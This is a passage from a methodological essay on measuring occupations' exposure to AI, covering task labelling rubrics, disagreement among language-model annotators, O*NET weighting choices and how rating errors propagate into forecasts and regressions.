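Worker surveys are the best source on differences within occupations, because they record the tasks, pay and education of the same person. Germany and Britain have repeated such surveys over one or two decades, and a recent British exposure index uses them. The World Bank's STEP survey covers some developing countries. Repeated surveys can also show whether tasks have changed within an occupation, because they don't carry old ratings forward as O*NET does.

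The main weakness of worker surveys is their lack of detail. An annotator needs to know whether a worker reconciles accounts or reviews contracts, but can infer little about this from the fact that she reads documents of more than 25 pages. Surveys also rarely have enough people in each occupation. Estimating the share of workers above a threshold to within 10 percentage points takes up to 96 people per occupation, or about 86,000 for 900 occupations, whereas Autor and Handel had 1,333.

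Errors in individual answers also make workers look more different than they are. Suppose workers' true exposure in an occupation averages 50% with a standard deviation of 15 points, and measurement error also has a standard deviation of 15 points. The observed standard deviation is then 21 points, and about 17% of workers appear to be above 70% when the true figure is 9%. A forecaster who replaces occupation averages with raw survey answers could go from underestimating the share of workers above 70% to overestimating it.

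Job advertisements offer far more cases. One study that Putka and colleagues reviewed for O*NET in 2026 used 12 million American vacancies. Advertisements are current and show differences within occupations, but employers write them to no common standard and may not have analyzed the job first. Putka and colleagues found no research from the past seven years that clearly addressed this problem. They still propose using advertisements in several of 16 new AI indices for O*NET, but only advertisements that have the features of a sound job description.

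That filter is sensible, but it may make the sample less representative. Large employers with personnel departments probably write fuller descriptions, so the clerk at the plumbing firm could drop out of the data. Advertisements are already a skewed sample because they describe vacancies rather than existing jobs. If half of all clerks stay for two years and half for ten, the short-stay jobs produce five-sixths of the vacancies.

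Meisenbacher and colleagues say researchers haven't made more use of job advertisements because access to the data is restricted and the data lack standardization. Their public data could show whether employers want different things from clerks in hospitals and clerks in construction, but separating two kinds of clerk within the same industry and state would require the individual advertisements. Even those seldom include the hours a task takes, so a forecaster would still need workers' answers to estimate what share of the week each duty takes up.

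## Checking the second rating: what AI can do

A survey can establish that bookkeeping clerks check figures every day, but not whether AI could do the checking. A forecast also needs an exposure label, which records whether AI could do the task. In the earlier example, a large error in the importance rating for using calculators and typewriters moved the clerks' exposure score by one percentage point. Changing the label on one of their 28 tasks from unexposed to exposed moves the score by about 3.6 points if all tasks count equally.

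### The halving test

The best-known labels come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2024). The paper counts a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time a person needs to do it without lowering the quality. Quality is considered equal if whoever receives the work wouldn't notice or care that a model had helped.

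| Label | Meaning | Value in the main score |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | The model saves less than half the time, or makes the result worse | 0 |
| E1 | The model alone, through a chat window, could halve the time | 1 |
| E2 | The model alone could not, but additional software built on it could | 0.5 |
| E3 | The task would need image capabilities; the analysis combines it with E2 | 0.5 |

Eloundou and colleagues call the 50% threshold somewhat arbitrary. It can also make a job seem more exposed than another in which AI saves more time. Suppose two clerks each have two tasks, and each task takes four hours a week. AI saves the first clerk 45% of the time on both tasks, or 3.6 hours a week, but her exposure is zero because neither task reaches the threshold. It saves the second clerk half the time on one task and none on the other, or two hours a week, and his exposure is 50%.

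*Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025) tested the threshold on British survey data. Raising it from a quarter of the time to half cut the share of jobs with exposure above 0.5 from 29% to 4%. The order of the tasks hardly changed (rank correlation 0.90).

The half credit for E2 has a similar effect. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) recalculates the 2023 scores with other values. With no credit for E2 tasks, 5.5 million US workers are in occupations with exposure above 0.5. With half credit the number is 36.2 million, and with full credit it is 74.1 million. Data can't settle which value is right, because the choice reflects how much a forecaster wants to count software that doesn't exist yet.

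### People and GPT-4 as annotators

Eloundou and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, themselves labeled a large sample of tasks and detailed work activities. They labeled the activities that clearly required physical work or dexterity, and contractors labeled the rest. The contractors had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models, so they knew the technology, but they did not come from a wide range of occupations. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that good labels need people who do the work or know it in depth.

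The contractors also mostly labeled activities without seeing which occupations they belonged to. The activity "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier who hands over chips and an online merchant who works entirely on a computer. GPT-4 received each task together with its occupation. This difference may explain some of the disagreement between people and GPT-4.

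| Annotators | What counts as a match | Same label | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and GPT-4 | Both say E1, or neither does | 80.8% | 0.22 |
| People and GPT-4 | Both choose the same one of E0, E1 and E2 | 65.6% | 0.59 |
| People and GPT-4 | Both say E1 or E2, or neither does | 82.1% | 0.65 |
| GPT-4 with two versions of the rubric | Both say E1, or neither does | 91.1% | 0.61 |
| GPT-4 with two versions of the rubric | Both choose the same one of E0, E1 and E2 | 76.0% | 0.71 |
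| GPT-4 with two versions of the rubric | Both say E1 or E2, or neither does | 82.4% | 0.68 |

The 80.8% looks much better than it is. People gave the E1 label to about 15% of tasks and GPT-4 to about 14%, so they would have matched on 75% of tasks if both had assigned the label at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. For E1 alone, kappa is 0.23, and GPT-4 gave the label to about a third of the tasks that people labeled E1. For E1 and E2 combined, kappa is 0.64, although the raw agreement is almost the same as for E1 alone. The annotators therefore agreed fairly well about what AI could eventually speed up with the right software, but poorly about what a chatbot could already do alone.

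Even these figures may overstate how closely GPT-4 agrees with people, because Eloundou and colleagues adjusted its instructions to bring its labels closer to a sample of human ones. The table also doesn't compare people's labels with each other, so it can't show whether people disagree with GPT-4 more than they disagree among themselves.

The labels are judgments about the systems of early 2023. When the annotators were working, ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 models, so GPT-4 was rating models weaker than itself. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) nevertheless describe the scores as a central input to the debate on the future of work.

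Mouchel and colleagues wrote a new rubric for 2026, in which the standard AI system can browse the web and work in ordinary office software through the worker's own account. Moving figures between two spreadsheets might have needed extra software in 2023 and been rated E2, but it could well be E1 under the new rubric. In one of the two versions of their index, which they calibrated to people's use of Claude, paralegals' exposure is 0.86, compared with 0.53 in the 2023 scores, and court reporters' exposure is 0.21, compared with 0.96. These differences also reflect new models and a new method, so they don't measure technical progress. A forecaster who uses the 2023 labels today should at least say when they were made.

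### Giving the same tasks to newer models

Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, tested how much the labels depend on the model that assigns them. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 label the same O*NET tasks using the same rubric, then processed the results in the same way. Average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51 across the models, a 3.6-fold difference. Pairs of models agreed on 57% to 73% of task labels, according to a summary of the study in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026).

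The spread is even larger for counts of high-risk occupations. In Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, Yin reports that one model rated 3% of occupations high-risk and another rated 51%. Yin's article *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026) says the shares of occupations with high exposure were 14% and 51%. That is probably a slip, because the working paper's 3.6-fold spread refers to average exposure.

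Yin and colleagues then used each set of scores in a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares how outcomes changed in more and less exposed groups. For individual workers, the size of the coefficient varied 2.4-fold depending on the model. For counties, one model's scores gave a statistically significant negative estimate, and another's gave a positive estimate that was not significant.

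#### Severity and ranking

Two models can disagree because one is stricter or because they rank jobs differently. Much of the disagreement here seems to come from strictness. With yes-or-no labels, a model that marks 14% of tasks as exposed and one that marks 51% can agree on at most 63% of tasks, even if the second model marks every task the first one does. Agreement of 57% between them would be close to that maximum.

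Ogut and Yin (2026), in *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor*, compared scores from the same three models and the original GPT-4 across 682 occupations. Pairwise correlations ranged from 0.88 to 0.93. This is hard to reconcile with Yin's comment to Northwestern that the models' rankings "barely correlate", unless she meant rankings of single tasks or of a small group of occupations. Averaging about 20 tasks for each occupation cancels out many of the disagreements over single tasks.

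The formula used earlier to compare workers' and analysts' ratings can roughly estimate how much each source of disagreement contributes to the difference between the two models' scores. Suppose the severe model's occupation scores average 0.14 with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the lenient model's average 0.51 with a standard deviation of 0.30. At a correlation of 0.88, the difference in average accounts for about 80% of the mean squared difference between the scores, the difference in spread for 13%, and imperfect correlation for 6%. The standard deviations are invented, but the difference in average would still account for most of the total under most plausible values.

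The remaining differences in ranking can still matter for a particular job. With a correlation of 0.88 and differences that follow a bell curve, about one occupation in 20 would differ between the two models by roughly one standard deviation or more, enough to move it from the middle of the ranking to the 83rd percentile. For example, Claude 4.5 rates accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 ranks them much lower. The ratings differ in a similar way for advertising managers and chief executives.

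Severity and spread may also explain part of the 2.4-fold range in the coefficients. If one model's scores are half as spread out as another's but otherwise identical, a regression on its raw scores gives a coefficient twice as large, but the predicted change for each occupation is the same with either model's scores. Ogut and Yin's employment coefficients for the four models differ only 1.3-fold.

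Adding a constant to every occupation's score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, can't explain why the county estimate changed sign. The models must have ranked or spaced the occupations differently in ways that affected the county averages. However, the difference between the two estimates could still be due to chance, even though only one is significant.

Henseke and colleagues also found that models differed in severity but ranked work similarly. They had nine models each rate 44 work activities in 25 groups of occupations, or 1,100 combinations. The rank correlations between pairs of models were 0.74 to 0.92, but the share of British jobs with exposure above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model. The researchers also measured how reliably a single rating reproduces the order of the 1,100 combinations when one part of the process changes.

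| What changed | Reliability of a single rating |
|---|---|
| Random variation between runs of the same model | 0.96 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.89 for GPT-4o |
| Wording of the instructions | 0.85 |
| Version of the model, within OpenAI | 0.84 |
| Version of the model, within Google | 0.75 |
| Company that made the model | 0.76 |

Running one model several times therefore makes the results look more certain than they are. Using models from several companies isn't enough either, because replacing one Google model with another changed the order about as much as switching companies. A forecaster who updates an index with the latest version of the same model may see exposure change even if the rubric and tasks stay the same.

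### What a short task statement leaves out

The models in these studies received the same task descriptions, so the text can't be the whole reason for their disagreement, but vague descriptions can add to it by leaving details open. The statement that bookkeeping clerks check figures for accuracy doesn't specify whether the records are on paper, which software the clerk already has, or how many errors the employer will accept. One model's rating might be based on a clerk with a stack of receipts, and another's on a clerk with a well-organized spreadsheet.

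Eloundou and colleagues noticed this kind of problem in their own labels. People and GPT-4 often struggled to label tasks for which good software already exists, such as making reservations. AI might halve the time for a worker who makes reservations by telephone but save almost no time for one who uses a booking system. People and GPT-4 also struggled to label tasks where a rule or custom requires human judgment, and tasks where several people would have to change their habits, such as meetings.

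Mouchel and colleagues tested how additional context affects models' labels. Seven models labeled 18,796 occupation-task pairs twice. In one version, they received the task, the related work activities and a description of the occupation. In the other, they also received up to five passages from news and research on AI, and six O*NET ratings of working conditions, such as the importance of being exact. They then had to split each task into smaller steps and base the label on the step that takes the most time.

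The added context lowered average exposure from 0.465 to 0.311, and the number of US workers in occupations above 0.5 fell from 69.0 million to 39.0 million. The ranking of tasks barely improved and by some measures became worse. A task that people had used Claude for outranked one they had not in about 81% of comparisons without context and 80% with it. The models also became slightly worse at separating physical tasks from others, although they gave more of the physical ones a score near zero.

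It isn't clear which addition lowered the scores, because the models received all of them together. Requiring a label for the longest step could have lowered them by itself. Suppose a nurse spends 50 minutes examining patients and 10 minutes writing notes. A model that bases its rating only on the notes might rate the task as exposed, but it can't ignore the examination if it has to label that step first.

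Even when Mouchel and colleagues gave the models context, the models' average scores on the calibration tasks ranged from 0.205 to 0.369. But the context they added was general information about the occupation, and they didn't rewrite the task statements. A better test of the database would take a few hundred statements, add the setting, tools and quality standard that workers report, and check whether the models disagree less.

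The wording of the question also matters. GPT-4 gave different labels to about a quarter of tasks under two versions of the 2023 rubric. In Henseke and colleagues' study, minor changes to the instructions had little effect, but changing the form of the answer had more. Their own rubric has a model divide 100% between the labels, while the original has it pick a single label. Agreement between the same model's ratings under these two rubrics was only 0.57, lower than the agreement between any two of the nine models that used the same rubric.

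Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's results suggest that a detailed rubric can produce much closer agreement, even with O*NET's short statements. They asked instead how easily developers could train AI on a task through reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results. A model first classifies the task as mainly physical or not. If it is not, the model scores it from 1 to 10 on eight features, such as how easily a computer can check the result. The rubric also includes an instruction to consider the occupation, since drafting letters is more routine for a legal secretary than for a chief executive.

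The main model's task scores correlated at 0.87 to 0.90 with those of two other models, and its occupation scores at about 0.97. Much of this agreement may come from the easy decision about which tasks are physical, because 44% of tasks were judged physical and scored zero. If the other 56% averaged 50 on the 100-point index, with a standard deviation of 15, two models that agreed perfectly about which tasks are physical would have a correlation of 0.83 even if their scores for the rest were uncorrelated. For a forecast about office work, the correlation among the non-physical tasks would be more useful.

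### O*NET's plan to use several models

Putka and colleagues argue for using language models as annotators because few people know both a job and what AI can do. An experienced bookkeeper may never have used an AI agent, while an engineer who builds agents may not know why a reconciliation fails. Human ratings are also expensive to renew for more than 800 occupations. They argue that a language model can draw on information about both the job and AI, and can repeat the ratings cheaply.

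They propose that O*NET consider 16 AI impact indices. Most come in pairs. One index covers automation, in which AI acts without human approval, and the other covers augmentation, in which AI helps a person who remains responsible.

| Indices | What the models would judge |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | Whether AI has the knowledge (1) or skill (2) an occupation requires; whether software skills (3) or skills from job advertisements (4) relate to AI |
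| 5–8 | Whether AI can automate or augment a single task (5, 6) or an occupation's tasks as a whole (7, 8) |
| 9–12 | The same for contextual behavior, such as helping colleagues |
| 13–16 | Whether AI can automate or augment tasks and contextual behavior together (13, 14), or the job in a particular advertisement (15, 16) |

Separating automation from augmentation would improve on the halving test, which gives the same label to a tool that drafts letters for a clerk and one that replaces her. Rating an occupation's tasks together could also account for how they depend on one another. Indices 1 and 2 look weaker because they compare AI with the level of knowledge or skill that O*NET lists for an occupation. Those level scales are unclear, and a model would have to assess whether AI has a "4" in speaking.

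Several language models would produce each index, and O*NET would combine their ratings. Putka and colleagues expect this to reduce the effect of any one model's quirks, and suggest estimating uncertainty from the variation between models. Each model would receive a definition of AI, the relevant O*NET text, a definition of what it is rating and a scale with clear anchors. It might also receive a summary of current AI applications, which another language model could write.

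#### Errors that models share

Averaging works well only if the models make different mistakes. If $m$ models have equal error variance $\sigma^2$ and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the error variance of their average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)$$

Averaging nine models' ratings reduces the error variance by 89% if their errors are independent, but by only 44% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, adding more models could never reduce the variance by more than half.

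Different models' errors are likely to show some correlation. In tests with known answers, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that nearly every pair of models, when both were wrong, agreed more often than random errors would imply. More accurate models had more correlated errors, so choosing only the best models could make the problem worse. These tests didn't involve exposure labels, which have no answer key, so the size of the correlation for O*NET tasks is unknown.

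Exposure ratings have other likely sources of shared error. The models were probably trained on many of the same articles about which jobs AI threatens, and may repeat their conclusions. Newer models may have been trained on accounts of how people use AI, in which case their labels could reflect what is already common instead of what is possible. A summary of AI applications that one model writes for all the others would add another source of error. If it omitted recent progress in accounting software, every model might underrate bookkeeping's exposure.

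Ogut and Yin looked for shared errors by removing the component that the four models' scores had in common. The correlations between what remained were below 0.1, which they take as support for treating the errors as independent. But this check can't detect a mistake that all four models make, because that mistake is part of the common component and is removed with it. Henseke and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own study, where the average of nine models has a reliability of 0.96, a figure that includes any bias the models share.

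Some of the agreement may also be fairly easy to achieve. Without using any AI scores, Ogut and Yin combined 232 O*NET ratings into a single scale that mainly separates desk work from manual work. This scale had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the four models' combined scores. The models' labels are clearly not random, but the models could agree this well mostly by separating desk jobs, such as editing, from manual jobs, such as roofing.

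O*NET could check for errors the models share, which agreement between them can't reveal, by timing people as they do a sample of tasks with and without current AI tools. For example, bookkeepers could reconcile the same set of accounts both ways while a supervisor checks the quality. A few hundred trials wouldn't cover the whole database, but they would show whether the models' ratings of AI are too high or too low on average.

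### Comparing the labels with the database ratings

The 57% agreement among models and the 0.93 reliability of O*NET's analysts measure different things, so the gap between them isn't enough to conclude that the labels are far worse. The percentage of matching labels falls when one rater is more severe than another, but severity doesn't affect the analysts' coefficient. The 0.93 is also the reliability of the average rating from eight analysts, most of whom could see earlier ratings.

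| Raters | What they rated | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| O*NET analysts | Importance of an ability across occupations | Reliability of one analyst, derived from the median for eight | 0.62 |
| Nine language models | 1,100 British combinations of activity and occupation | Reliability of one model | 0.75 |
| Four language models | AI exposure of 682 occupations | Correlation between two models | 0.88 to 0.93 |
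| Three language models | O*NET tasks | Same label | 57% to 73% |
| People and GPT-4 | O*NET tasks | Same label | 66% |

The first three results are roughly comparable because they all ignore differences in severity. On that basis, one language model ranks jobs at least as consistently as one analyst. But the comparison favors the models, because the scores for the 682 occupations average many tasks, while each analyst's rating covers a single ability.

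The labels are clearly weaker than the database ratings on severity. Analysts' ratings of the same ability typically have a standard deviation of 0.35 points, or 9% of the importance scale's range, and the figure is about 13% even for occupations that seem to be new. In Yin and colleagues' study, the three models' average scores have a standard deviation of at least 18% of the exposure scale, even though each average covers thousands of tasks and random errors have largely canceled out. A forecaster who ranks broad groups of occupations can reasonably worry about the labels and the database ratings equally, but the labels are the bigger problem for someone counting how many workers are exposed.

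## Combining the ratings and carrying their errors into a forecast

A mistake in a task's weight or label changes the occupation's exposure score. The size of the change depends mainly on the kind of weight.

### Choosing the weights

*Estimating time spent on work tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways to weight tasks: equally, with double weight for core tasks, by importance, by importance multiplied by frequency, and by estimated share of working time.

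The table applies these weights to an invented occupation with four tasks, whose importance ratings are 4.5, 4.0, 3.5 and 3.0. The first two are core tasks, and the first and third are exposed to AI. The average worker does the first task 260 times a year for two hours each time, the second 780 times for ten minutes, the third 104 times for four hours, and the fourth 24 times for two hours.

| Weight | Task 1 (exposed) | Task 2 | Task 3 (exposed) | Task 4 | Score |
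|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.50 |
| Core tasks double | 33% | 33% | 17% | 17% | 0.50 |
| Importance | 30% | 27% | 23% | 20% | 0.53 |
| Importance × frequency | 25% | 66% | 8% | 2% | 0.32 |
| Frequency | 22% | 67% | 9% | 2% | 0.31 |
| Working time | 47% | 12% | 37% | 4% | 0.84 |

The first three scores are almost the same because those weights vary so little. The last three range from 0.31 to 0.84, even though the labels are the same, because task 2 is frequent but quick.

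A forecast of hours saved requires each task's share of working time. Importance is a reasonable weight for other questions, such as how much of a job's important work AI could help with. Multiplying importance by frequency is harder to justify, since a task that matters twice as much doesn't take twice as long.

### Estimating shares of working time

O*NET doesn't record how many hours workers spend on each task. Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, estimate the shares from relevance and frequency. They convert O*NET's seven frequency categories into 1, 4, 24, 104, 260, 780 and 2,080 occasions a year, from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more". The average number of occasions for task $k$, counting workers who never do it as zero, is

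$$\mu_k=R_k\sum_{r=1}^{7}F_{kr}\,c_r \qquad\qquad \pi_k=\frac{\mu_k}{\sum_j \mu_j}$$

Here $R_k$ is the proportion of workers who do the task, $F_{kr}$ is the proportion of those workers who choose category $r$, and $c_r$ is the number of occasions for that category. The task's share is $\pi_k$. If 80% of workers do a task, and half of those workers do it daily and the other half more than weekly, $\mu_k$ is 0.8 × (130 + 52), or about 146 occasions a year.

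These shares equal shares of working time only under the strong assumption that every task in an occupation takes equally long each time it is done. For farm labor contractors, Bouquet and Sheffi estimate that supervising workers accounts for 24% of the job and paying wages for 17%. Supervising a crew probably takes much longer each time than handing out pay, so the true gap in working time is likely to be wider. The estimate for paying wages is also imprecise, with a standard error of 7.3 percentage points and a 95% interval from about 3% to 32%.

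Bouquet and Sheffi tested the assumption by supposing that non-routine tasks take longer than routine ones. The original shares explain 86% of the variation in the adjusted shares if non-routine tasks take twice as long, and 56% if they take five times as long. The test gives all non-routine tasks the same multiplier, so it doesn't account for differences in length among them, such as between answering a complaint and designing a study.

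The conversion to yearly counts also affects the shares. When Bouquet and Sheffi compressed the scale so that the most frequent category counted 100 times as much as the least frequent, instead of 2,080 times, the new shares closely matched the originals ($R^2$ = 0.97). A conversion based on a 365-day year, with larger counts for monthly and weekly tasks, produced shares that matched less closely ($R^2$ = 0.67), although the order of the tasks was similar.

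Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to estimate the missing durations. For each of 876 occupations, they had GPT-5.2 compare pairs of tasks and pick the one that takes longer to do once, and used its choices to rank the tasks. They then calculated durations that match the ranking and add up to a seven-hour day when multiplied by O*NET's frequencies. When several sets of durations fit, they chose the one with the largest gap between the longest and shortest task.

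A ranking gives the order of the tasks but not how much longer one takes than another, so the calculated durations depend partly on the method. The method requires a minimum gap between neighboring tasks, and in 64% of occupations the full set of gaps didn't fit. In those occupations, the researchers removed the ranking requirement for at least one task, starting with the shortest. A task without that requirement can receive almost no time, so the results may understate the time spent on quick, frequent work.

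They also had 52 workers in five occupations rank their own tasks by duration. The method's rankings correlated with the workers' combined rankings at 0.50 to 0.66 (Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1). Individual workers' rankings matched the combined rankings about as well as the method's did. This is fairly good evidence for the method's ordering of tasks by duration, at least in those occupations, but it doesn't test whether the estimated hours are accurate.

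The choice of weights had a large effect on individual occupations. Weighting tasks by their share of working time, instead of counting core tasks double, lowered massage therapists' exposure from 44% to 16%. The higher figure came mostly from treatment plans and records, which AI can help with. Actuaries' exposure rose from 37% to 89%, because negotiating and explaining contracts take up several task statements but, by these estimates, little of the day. Eleven of the 25 occupations on the most exposed list changed. Bookkeeping clerks dropped off the list even though their score rose from 76% to 80%, because other occupations' scores rose more.

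The two sets of time shares rest on conflicting ideas about how a task's frequency relates to the time spent on it. Bouquet and Sheffi argue that frequency is the main influence on how workers divide their time. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' estimates, frequency has a statistically significant correlation with time in only 131 of the 876 occupations, and the average correlation among those is negative (−0.32). Records of how long workers spend on each task could resolve this conflict. Until someone collects them, a forecaster should run the forecast with each set and treat any result that depends on the choice as uncertain.

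### Comparing errors in weights and labels

With importance weights, the four-task occupation scores 8/15, or 0.53. If the first task's importance is really 0.6 points lower and the second's 0.6 points higher, the score falls to 7.4/15, or 0.49. If the importance ratings are right but the third task is not really exposed, the score falls to 4.5/15, or 0.30. One wrong label therefore lowers the score almost six times as much as two sizeable rating errors that both push it down.

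The reason is clear from the approximate effect of each kind of error on the score $E$:

$$\text{wrong label: } \frac{w_t}{\sum_j w_j} \qquad\qquad \text{wrong weight: } \frac{\Delta w_t\,(x_t-E)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

A wrong label affects the occupation's score more than a typical rating error does, because it adds or removes the task's whole weight. A rating error changes the weight by only $\Delta w_t$, which the formula multiplies by the difference between the task's label $x_t$ and the occupation's score, about half in this example. Importance ratings are mostly between 3 and 5, so $\Delta w_t$ is typically small compared with the weight.

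Frequency weights can reverse this result. Suppose workers report doing the first task hourly and the other three daily. With Bouquet and Sheffi's counts, the score is 2,340/2,860, or 0.82. If they really do the first task daily, all four tasks have equal weight and the score is 0.50. The reporting error therefore raises the score by 32 points, whereas relabeling the third task would change it by only 9.

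In ability-based scores, the database ratings can matter more than the links between AI and abilities for the ranking of occupations. Felten and colleagues use the same links for every occupation, so an error in a link affects all of them. Suppose AI's link to oral comprehension is 0.8 and its link to static strength is 0.1. Occupation A gives these abilities weights of 4 and 2 and scores 0.57. Occupation B gives them 3.6 and 2.4 and scores 0.52. Raising the first link to 0.9 lifts the scores to 0.63 and 0.58, so A still leads. But if A's weights are each wrong by 0.4 points, the two occupations could be tied.

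A short task list makes errors from both labels and time shares larger, but doesn't by itself change which is larger. The time-share error can become the larger one when a single task takes most of the time. If an exposed task is listed at 90% of the time and an unexposed one at 10%, mislabeling the smaller task changes the score by 10 points. If the true shares are 70% and 30%, correcting them changes the score by 20 points.

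### Errors that raters share across tasks

Random mistakes partly cancel when a score averages many tasks. If a fifth of labels are wrong, the error in each label has a standard deviation of about 0.4. If an occupation has 20 equally weighted tasks and the errors are independent, the error in its score has a standard deviation of 0.4/√20, or about 0.09.

But the same annotator usually labels all 20 tasks. A language model that underrates accounting software will probably do so for reconciling accounts, checking figures and preparing payroll. The formula for averaging several models' ratings also applies here, with the number of tasks replacing the number of models. If the label errors have a correlation of 0.25, the standard deviation of the score's error is 0.21 instead of 0.09. Even an unlimited number of tasks would only reduce it to 0.20.

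Shared errors in importance ratings do less harm if they raise or lower every task's rating by a similar amount, because dividing by the total weight removes most of the effect. They don't cancel if they affect one kind of task more than others. If clerks consistently overrate the importance of work that requires judgment, and AI is worse at that work, the occupation's estimated exposure will be too low however many clerks answer.

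### How errors affect a regression

Economists often use exposure scores to explain an outcome such as pay. Suppose the true relationship is $Y=\alpha+\beta T+u$, where $T$ is true exposure and $u$ is everything else that affects the outcome, which for now has no connection with $T$. The forecaster has only the score $X=T+e$. If the error $e$ is random, with no connection to either $T$ or $u$, the estimated coefficient is

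$$b=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(X,Y)}{\operatorname{var}(X)}=\beta\,\frac{\operatorname{var}(T)}{\operatorname{var}(T)+\operatorname{var}(e)}$$

The fraction on the right is the score's reliability. With a reliability of 0.8, the estimate is on average 80% of the true coefficient, a bias economists call attenuation. If pay really falls by 1% for every 10 points of exposure, the forecaster will find a fall of about 0.8%.

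Adding control variables can make attenuation much worse, because they remove real differences in exposure but leave the noise. If accurately measured controls explain a proportion $R^2$ of the variation in the score, the reliability of what remains is

$$\frac{r-R^2}{1-R^2}$$

where $r$ is the original reliability. Suppose $r$ is 0.8 and the regression controls for whether people can do the job from home, which has a correlation of 0.82 with exposure. Then $R^2$ is 0.67, and only 39% of the true coefficient survives.

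It is tempting to treat attenuation as a safety margin and assume that the real effect must be at least as large as the estimate. That is safe only for random error. Non-classical error, which has some connection with true exposure or with the outcome, can bias the coefficient in either direction:

$$b=\frac{\beta\left[\operatorname{var}(T)+\operatorname{cov}(T,e)\right]+\operatorname{cov}(e,u)}{\operatorname{var}(X)}$$

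If raters avoid extremes, the score may rise by only half a point for each point of true exposure. In that case $\operatorname{cov}(T,e)$ is negative and, without any other error, the estimated coefficient is twice its true value.

Error correlated with the outcome is more dangerous than random error. Language models may have been trained on text saying that certain occupations are losing jobs, and may label them as exposed for that reason. Suppose the score has a variance of 1, AI has no effect on employment ($\beta=0$), and the covariance between $e$ and $u$ is −0.1. The regression will wrongly estimate that employment falls by 0.1 for each unit of exposure. If the true effect were a gain of 0.05, and random error reduced the score's reliability to 0.8, the same covariance would produce an estimate of −0.06, which has the wrong sign.

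O*NET's old task lists can cause errors of this kind, because they may describe current work least accurately in the occupations that AI has changed most. But differences between workers in the same occupation don't bias the coefficient if the occupation's average exposure is right and individuals vary around it for reasons unconnected with the rest of the regression. In that case, giving every worker the average only makes the estimate less precise.

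Dividing a coefficient by the score's reliability corrects only for random error, and every relevant mistake must be counted as error in the reliability figure. In the nine language models' figure of 0.96, any bias they share is counted as true variation, so dividing by it would correct too little.

### A procedure for carrying errors into the results

The simplest way to measure how much these errors matter is to recalculate the forecast many times with different plausible inputs. The following procedure uses a single O*NET release, a fixed set of employment figures and a threshold chosen in advance.

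1. **Redraw the O*NET ratings.** For each importance rating, draw a value from a bell curve with the published average and standard error, and keep it between 1 and 5. Do the same for relevance, keeping it between 0% and 100%, and reassign tasks as core or supplemental each time. Repeat this at least 1,000 times.
2. **Redraw the labels.** Choose one annotator at random and use all of that annotator's labels for the run. Choosing a new annotator for each task would make shared mistakes cancel and produce a misleadingly narrow range.
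3. **Change the weights.** Repeat the exercise with equal weights, double weight for core tasks, importance, and at least two sets of time shares.
4. **Change the classification conversion.** If the employment data use different occupation codes, try other reasonable ways of matching and combining the codes.
5. **Record three results for each run.** These are every occupation's score, its rank, and the share of employment in occupations above the threshold.
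6. **Report the sources of variation separately.** For the redrawn ratings, give the range that contains the middle 95% of results. For annotators, weights and conversions, give the lowest and highest results, because nobody knows how likely each choice is to be right.

Frequency ratings need more care in the first step because the proportions in the seven categories must add up to 100%. O*NET publishes a standard error for each category but not the correlations between them. Bouquet and Sheffi therefore choose the smallest set of correlations that fits the published errors and keeps the total at 100%. They treat errors in different tasks as independent, which is doubtful when the same workers rate all the tasks. The accompanying dataset, *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work: Data*, provides average yearly counts and shares for each O*NET version from 20.1 onward, so a forecaster can also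 check the effect of changing the release.

Where occupation experts' ratings have no standard error, the forecaster can borrow a standard deviation from similar tasks in other occupations and divide it by the square root of the number of experts. Excluding these occupations would be a mistake because they are not a random sample. For ability-based scores, the standard errors of analysts' ratings are probably too small wherever the analysts saw earlier ratings, so it is worth repeating the runs with those errors doubled.

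Conversions can also remove much of the workforce from the analysis. Bouquet and Sheffi converted their shares for 661 O*NET occupations to census codes, which resulted in 290 occupations covering 65% of US labor input. A further conversion to an older classification reduced coverage to 46%.

The next table applies part of the procedure to the four-task occupation. It uses a standard error of 0.12 for each importance rating and two annotators who disagree only about the third task.

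| What varies | Range of the score |
|---|---|
| Importance ratings, within their sampling error | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Annotator, with importance weights | 0.30 to 0.53 |
| Weights, with the original labels | 0.31 to 0.84 |
| Annotator and weights together | 0.22 to 0.84 |

The other rows show that this occupation's position relative to a threshold of 0.5 depends on choices the sampling error doesn't cover. A forecaster who reported only the sampling error would put the occupation safely above that threshold.

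For a regression, the forecaster should estimate the coefficient separately with each annotator's scores and report all of the results. A formula by the statistician Donald Rubin summarizes them in one variance:

$$V=\bar W+\left(1+\frac{1}{m}\right)B$$

$\bar W$ is the average sampling variance, $B$ is the variance of the coefficients across annotators, and $m$ is the number of annotators. The interval is only a rough guide, because the formula was designed for missing data and a handful of language models is not a random sample of all possible annotators.

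If every annotator makes the same mistake, a forecaster can at least test how large it would have to be to matter, for example by changing the labels of all tasks that involve spreadsheets and checking whether the conclusion still holds.

### Application to pay and vacancies in Britain

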